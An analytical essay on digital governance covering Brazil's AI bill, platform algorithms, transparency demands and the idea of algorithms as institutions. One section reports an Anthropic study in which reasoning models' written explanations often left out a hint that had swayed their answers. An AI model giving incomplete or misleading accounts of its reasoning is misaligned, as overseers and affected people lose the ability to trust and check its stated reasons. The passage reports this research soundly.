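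A later collection of papers in the journal *Information, Communication & Society* examines whether people trust such arrangements and accept their authority. Dylag, Flonk and colleagues summarise its themes in *New Special Issue*. Polycentric governance requires cooperation across sectors and borders, and conflicts between values such as free speech and national sovereignty can weaken trust. Combining laws, standards and technologies can increase trust, though some tools work better than others. In one of the papers, Ellie Rennie, Jason Potts and Joshua Tan study validators, the participants who check transactions on a blockchain, and how much power groups of them have over networks that are supposed to have no centre. They conclude that controlling this power takes politics, so removing the central authority from a system does not guarantee that power will stay dispersed.

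None of this shows that polycentric governance produces better results than a strong regulator or a lightly regulated market. Almeida acknowledges that people have proposed many policies and principles for digital governance but have rarely evaluated their effectiveness systematically.

He recommends that anyone choosing a policy ask how much it would improve the situation, what it would cost, and which alternative would bring the highest net benefit. One of his examples is whether platforms' own rules or national law should govern content moderation. He thus treats this choice as a matter for evidence, although the book's subtitle seems to settle it in advance. The evidence would be hard to produce, since calculating net benefit would require putting a value on free expression.

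### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's proposed law on artificial intelligence, PL 2338/2023, is a difficult test for the idea that governance can avoid expanding the state. The book predates the bill and does not make this comparison.

The bill sorts AI systems by risk. As Vilela explains, it would ban those with excessive risk, such as weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. High-risk systems, in fields such as health, would have to meet strict requirements for transparency, security and human supervision. A voluntary forum could not impose these binding duties on an unwilling company.

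A National System for AI Regulation and Governance, the SIA, would supervise the law. Brasil de Fato (2024) describes it as a group of state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and experts supervised by the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority. In comments on an earlier draft, ANPD (2024) called this kind of design "hybrid" because agencies such as Anatel and the Central Bank would keep their roles while one authority coordinated them. The ANPD also considered itself the most suitable body to lead, though other agencies might disagree.

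This design expands the state's role by adding duties and official supervision, but it is partly polycentric because it spreads the work among agencies that already know their sectors. How polycentric it would be depends on the coordinator's power over the other agencies. A legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil (2025) examines a possible conflict in the bill. The bill makes one authority a "residual regulator", presumably for areas that no sector agency covers, but also proposes to let it set guidelines that the sector agencies must follow, which would place it above them.

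The federal government added a companion bill, PL 6237/2025, on 8 December 2025. CGI.br explains that the aim was to avoid a constitutional defect, because only the president may propose certain laws on how the executive is organised. The text that IAB (2026) reproduces puts the system under a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence, made up of the heads of up to five ministries and of the ANPD. Digital Policy Alert's *Law establishing the National System for the Development, Regulation, and Governance* also lists two committees of experts and civil society representatives. These experts and representatives would have places in the system but not on its highest council, which resembles the arrangement that De Magalhães Santos criticised in E-Digital.

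A presentation on the website of the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house of Congress, offers a more polycentric alternative. Sector agencies would remain sovereign in their own fields, and the members of the SIA would elect one member to coordinate it for two years. The SIA would harmonise rules and share good practice. This would stop one agency from dominating, but a coordinator with a short term and little authority might struggle to settle a dispute, such as one between the Central Bank and the ANPD.

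Overlapping centres can evidently block a rule as well as improve it. The Senate approved the bill in December 2024, but it was still not law in late 2026. In June 2026 Hugo Motta, the president of the lower house, said that deputies were still drafting their text and needed to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Amado and Bitencourt (2026), in *Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições*, traced the delay to a quarrel between President Lula and the president of the Senate, and expected progress after the October elections. On 1 October the bill was before the lower house with 37 other proposals attached (Senado Notícias, 2026, *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada*).

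The bill's passage through Congress also raises the question of corporate influence. *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (2026), a critical report of 27 November, looks at Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the deputy in charge of the text. Ribeiro had also steered a bill on tax incentives for data centres, argued for looser AI rules, and visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip. These facts do not prove improper influence, and the government had proposed the incentives. Still, companies can seek influence in a legislature as well as in a multistakeholder forum.

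Deputies moved faster on competition. On 3 December 2026 the lower house finished voting on a separate bill against anti-competitive conduct by digital platforms and sent it to the Senate. Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara conclui votação do projeto que regulamenta concorrência de mercados digitais* describes a new unit inside Cade, the competition authority, and an advisory council with members from universities and non-governmental organisations. Cade's tribunal would keep the final decision, so it would be clear who is responsible for a mistake. To counter the monopolies that Filgueiras and Almeida fear, the bill would give a state agency more power and outsiders an advisory role.

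## Algorithms and platforms

Any body that regulates a platform will need staff who understand the algorithms that rank sellers, filter posts and predict what people will do. The book is about two questions, how to govern with digital technologies and how to govern the technologies themselves, and such algorithms are central to both.

The same system often raises both questions. An agency that screens benefit claims by software is governing with technology, and a court that examines whether the software refused someone unfairly is governing the technology. Brazil's social security office has such a system, which Maria Alejandra Nicolás and Rafael Cardoso Sampaio studied in 2024. According to the summary in Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Governance*, the system shortened the waiting list but increased automatic refusals and made the service more unequal for poor and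 elderly people. A shorter waiting list is therefore not enough to show that the system succeeded. Judging the refusals would require knowing how many were later reversed by officials or courts, and even that figure would leave out people who never appealed.

### Decisions about people

One example in *Governance for the Digital World* is the power of private platforms over markets and speech. A shop owner on Amazon depends on where a product appears in the search results, and a small newspaper depends on whether Facebook shows its articles. Neither can see how the platform's algorithm works, so they can't tell whether a sudden drop in visitors comes from a new rule, a mistake or a better competitor.

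Other examples concern governments, whose decisions are harder to escape. The risk scores that courts have used in sentencing typically compare a person with earlier offenders who had similar records, so a defendant may get a longer sentence partly because of what other people did. In immigration and refugee cases, some countries use software that recognises faces or dialects. If an applicant grew up near a border and speaks a mixed dialect, an official who trusts the result might wrongly conclude that the applicant is lying.

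Software that searches for children at risk can also produce mostly false alarms, because serious danger is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of 100,000 children are in danger, and that the software flags 80% of them and 5% of the others. It would correctly flag 800 children, miss 200 and wrongly flag 4,950, so about six out of seven flags would be false alarms. That might be acceptable if a flag led to a friendly visit, but not if it led to a child's removal from home. Officials therefore need rules about what they may do with a flag, as well as better software.

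Bias can make such errors repeatedly affect the same people. Evangelista argues, for example, that a system that guides police stops will inevitably discriminate against Black people if it relies on past police behavior.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the police have long sent eight of their ten patrols to district A, where most residents are Black, and two to district B. If each patrol records five offences a month, the records contain 40 offences in A and 10 in B. Software trained on these records forecasts four times as much crime in A and recommends the same split of patrols, so the same pattern is recorded again. If the software instead sends every patrol to the district with the most recorded crime, A gets all ten and the patrols no longer record any crime in B. Deleting race from the records would not help, because district correlates with race.

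"Inevitably" is a little too strong. Designers could use surveys of crime victims, which don't depend on where the police patrol, although some victims don't disclose crimes in surveys either.

### Why source code is not enough

An outsider who read the patrol software's source code might find only a neutral-looking method for forecasting offences from earlier ones, because the bias comes from the records of those earlier offences. *Enhancing Algorithmic Transparency*, by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, similarly argues that outsiders cannot interpret raw information from platforms without the training data and the company's internal policies.

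Evangelista reports further reasons why Filgueiras and Almeida consider publishing the code insufficient, one of which is that some systems learn. A learning recommender adjusts a large set of numbers as it processes data, and these numbers affect its recommendations at least as much as the code does. The recommendations could therefore change completely while the code stayed the same. When Twitter published much of its recommendation code in March 2023, it left out the training data and the learned numbers.

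Even experts struggle to understand the code, partly because systems are built in layers. On a video platform, one program might select a thousand candidate videos, another rank them, another remove those that break the rules, and another insert advertisements. A specialist could understand each program and still fail to predict what a viewer will see.

Companies also guard their code as a financial asset, which makes compulsory publication politically difficult. Some secrecy also protects users, since spammers who know a ranking formula can exploit it. *Algocracy, Algorithmic Institutionalism, Digital Rationality and Risks to Democracy* (Cantarini, 2024) describes techniques proposed by the computer scientist Joshua Kroll that could reduce this conflict between secrecy and disclosure. With a cryptographic commitment, an organisation deposits a sealed digital fingerprint of its decision rule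 before using the rule. An inspector who later sees the rule can confirm that nobody changed it after a complaint. With a zero-knowledge proof, the organisation can show that a decision followed the rule without revealing the rule. Both techniques can expose inconsistency, but they would not detect an unfair rule that the organisation applies consistently.

Source code is still useful because it can expose a deliberate instruction, such as one that puts a company's own products first, that information about training data might not reveal.

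### What to ask for instead

Filgueiras and Almeida want the people responsible for a system to justify and explain it to governments and society. Evangelista says this would require supervision by independent bodies, information about the data and variables, reasons for particular decisions, and an account of how the system calculates, classifies, predicts and learns. He adds that such transparency would let people find out which variables led a social network to recommend a post or video to a particular user.

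Suppose a woman with back pain opens a video platform, and the video at the top of the page sells a fake cure. The table applies each demand to this recommendation.

| Demand | What the woman or a regulator would learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Independent oversight | Test accounts show how often the platform recommends the video to people who search for pain relief | What happened on her own screen, if the company kept no record |
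| Origin and collection of data | The platform recorded her searches, viewing history and pauses | Whether the records are right, for instance if her brother used her phone |
| Variables used | Her interest in back pain, her age and the video's popularity all counted | How much each counted, and whether one of them stands in for her state of health |
| Reasons for the decision | "You watched three videos about back pain" | Whether this was the real cause, and why a doctor's video did not appear instead |
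| How the system classifies, predicts and learns | It grouped her with similar viewers, predicted a long viewing time and treats long viewing as success | How it will behave after further learning, and whether the video harmed her |

A regulator would probably benefit most from knowing how the system learns, because this shows what goal the company has set for it. If the goal is long viewing, the system will recommend gripping videos about fake cures to many people, and correcting one woman's data will not solve the problem. She would probably find it more useful to know why a video was recommended to her, especially if she could then switch off recommendations related to her health.

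Fully explaining why a platform recommended a video to someone could invade other people's privacy. Platforms often recommend a video because viewers with similar histories watched it, so a full explanation would include those viewers' histories.

Explanations also do little for people who have nowhere to complain. Nieuwenhuizen (2025), in *Trust and transparency in algorithmic governance*, criticises research on government algorithms for focusing on explainability and source code while neglecting the organisations around them. The list that Evangelista reports partly avoids this criticism because it includes independent oversight. But an overseer who can only publish findings is much weaker than one who can order the platform to change its system.

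### Do stated reasons match the real ones?

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether AI models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

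Both models date from early 2025, and a video recommender does not work like a language model. The result is still a warning to any agency that lets a language model draft both a decision and the reasons for it, because those reasons may be fluent and plausible but incomplete.

Experiments are a better way to check a platform's stated reason for a recommendation. A regulator with access to the system could remove the back-pain videos from a copy of the woman's history and run the recommender again. If the fake cure still appeared at the top, the stated reason would be wrong or incomplete. The regulator could repeat this for thousands of accounts, which no user could do alone.

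The cause of a decision also differs from its justification. An official who refuses a benefit must show that the law permits the refusal. The claimant's file may be enough to show this, even if nobody fully understands why the software flagged the case. Cantarini, discussing the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, writes that AI calculates but does not justify. If that is right, the duty to justify decisions belongs to the people who use the system, and Filgueiras and Almeida also assign it to them.

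### From governed algorithms to governing ones

The 2021 book presents institutions mainly as something society needs in order to govern algorithms. Filgueiras and Almeida then began working with Ricardo Mendonça on how algorithms affect social rules. Their 2022 article in *IEEE Internet Computing*, quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Algorithms and Institutions*, describes algorithms as central to a re-engineering of society because they often decide who gets a job, a benefit or a visa.

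In the introduction to *Algorithmic Institutionalism*, Mendonça, Filgueiras and Almeida (2023) argue that algorithms change existing institutions and can also be institutions themselves, since they set the context in which people interact and encourage or restrain certain behaviour. The book examines public security, government platforms and recommendation systems.

*Algorithmic Institutionalism* (Almeida, 2024), a set of lecture slides, lists six things to study in an algorithm: its design, history, rules and effects on power, the ways people game it, and the public arguments about it. Gaming is a useful addition to the 2021 book's list of disclosures. People who want to spread extremist content can learn what a recommender promotes and adjust their posts, so a regulator needs to watch the users as well as the code.

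The more important addition concerns legitimacy. Almeida argues that algorithmic systems exercise power without the authorisation and accountability that democracies expect. Authorisation means that there is an accepted way of granting power, and accountability means that someone must answer for its use. In January 2025 he, Mendonça and Filgueiras added that algorithms gain legitimacy from the results people expect of them, without the burdens of democratic decision-making. They called for a network of different institutions to oversee algorithms, with citizens from many countries taking part. This proposal continues the 2021 book's preference for polycentric and collaborative governance, but on the stronger basis that people should have a say in algorithms because algorithms make rules for them.

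Cantarini finds the claim about authorisation imprecise. Data protection laws in Brazil and the European Union already specify when an organisation may process personal data, so it is unclear whether the three authors mean that no legal basis exists, that the existing ones are inadequate or that people's consent is fictional. They could answer that permission to use someone's data is different from permission to make rules for that person. This answer works well for a sentencing score, which a legislature could approve or forbid, but less well for a video recommender, because newspaper editors also choose what to show people without being elected. Accountability seems a more reasonable demand to make of private platforms than authorisation.

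Almeida's slides suggest that both are achievable. They describe an algorithm that gives patients an allocation score, which can determine who lives, and list four ways of governing it: participation, transparency, forecasting and auditing. The same four appear in David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code*, about the rules for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. According to Almeida, governance changed the algorithm's logic. But patients, surgeons and officials shared an interest in a fair system for kidneys, whereas a platform may lose money by making its recommender fairer.

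### Is an algorithm an institution?

Almeida's slides, like the 2021 book, emphasize lasting rules and practices. A recommender can have both. Its rule that long viewing counts as success may last for years, even as its engineers change, and video makers learn to work by it.

Cantarini raises two serious objections. Systems that learn may be too unstable to count as institutions, and people who do not know that an algorithm is judging them cannot learn or accept its values. The stability objection is weaker, because a system's outputs can vary every day while its aim stays the same. The awareness objection is stronger if, as March and Olsen argue, people follow rules that suit their role. A driver who studies how Uber assigns trips resembles a member of an institution, as does a judge who uses a risk score. A prisoner who has never heard of the score does not, but an institution can still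 affect people who do not understand it.

Cantarini also doubts that something that threatens fundamental rights should be called an institution, if institutions are what make life together possible. This definition is too strict. Slavery was an institution even though it violated fundamental rights, and calling it one did not excuse it.

The dating apps in Almeida's slides raise a different problem, because the institution there seems to be the platform rather than the algorithm. On Tinder anyone could send the first message, while on Bumble only women could. Bumble's rule shaped behaviour, but it was a company policy written into software, and the company loosened it in April 2024. Almeida and his co-authors partly accept this, since they describe platforms as broader institutions with algorithms nested inside them.

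The word "institution" stretches too far if it covers every algorithm. In his review in Pesquisa FAPESP (2026), Kon mentions algorithms that put names in alphabetical order or turn colour pictures black and white, and few people would call these institutions. A sentencing score has power only because courts use it. It would be more exact to say that an algorithm becomes part of an institution when an organisation relies on it and people adapt to its results. Cantarini makes a similar suggestion, to speak of a process of institutionalisation. Describing algorithms this way also makes it harder for a company to blame the algorithm for a decision.

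Other reviewers were more favourable. Kon credits the three authors with avoiding two extremes, treating algorithms as living agents and treating them as neutral tools. Fernandes (2024), in *Book Review- Algorithmic Institutionalism*, calls the book excellent and says that algorithms, like laws, create rights and duties, but usually without a democratic process. He adds that democratising them would also require more democratic national institutions and new global ones.

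Cantarini thinks the three authors rely too heavily on the idea that calling algorithms institutions will lead people to democratise them, and finds little on how to monitor or enforce democratic values. This is a fair criticism. In the Fulbrighter Network interview *Snapshots presents Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça, Fernando Filgueiras and Virgílio Almeida* (2024), the three point out that societies have democratised other complex institutions before. But workers and women won the vote through long campaigns against people who benefited from their exclusion, and a new theory of algorithms does not create a comparable movement. Cantarini's complaint that the authors leave out social justice is less convincing, at least for Almeida, who calls it an integral part of governance in his slides.

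### Filgueiras on the digital state

Filgueiras has since returned to how governments use technology. In *Mudanças sociais, instrumentos digitais de ação pública e reengenharia sociotécnica do Estado* (2025), he argues that digital tools are silently reforming the Brazilian state. New software for checking claims, for example, might change who receives a benefit with hardly any of the public debate that a bill to change who qualifies would attract. He argues that such tools alter the balance of power between the state and citizens, so choosing them is not a neutral technical matter.

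The Spanish version of the essay, *Cambios sociales y reingeniería sociotécnica del Estado* (2025), covers Latin America as a whole and is gloomier at one point. Filgueiras writes in both versions that technique drives the new reforms, but he adds in Portuguese that they have democratic potential and in Spanish that technique drives them at the expense of politics. Both versions later describe digital change as an opportunity, so he is probably worried about how governments are using it rather than opposed to it.

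"Governance for the Digital World" argues that people should stay in control of algorithmic systems by supervising the input data, adjusting the design and evaluating the results. It also supports audits, trials under a regulator's supervision, and co-design, in which citizens help to create a service. Human control will achieve little, though, if reviewers don't have enough time. An official who must review 200 automated refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

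In the short book *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (December 2025), Filgueiras argues that AI changes how governments produce knowledge, through a "hybrid intelligence" that arises when people and machines interact. He denies that this means handing policy over to machines. Mistakes could still become harder to trace when an official's judgements and a system's outputs influence each other, because both may have contributed to a bad decision. His call for human control would therefore work better if a named official had to answer for each decision.

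Control also depends on who owns the equipment. Filgueiras cites United Nations figures showing that European countries have 308 cloud providers, companies that rent out storage and computing power, while all of Latin America has 41. He fears that the region will supply raw data to an industry based elsewhere, and argues that digital government needs heavy public investment. He now wants the state to do more, at least on infrastructure, which is hard to reconcile with the 2021 book's subtitle, "Neither More State nor More Market".
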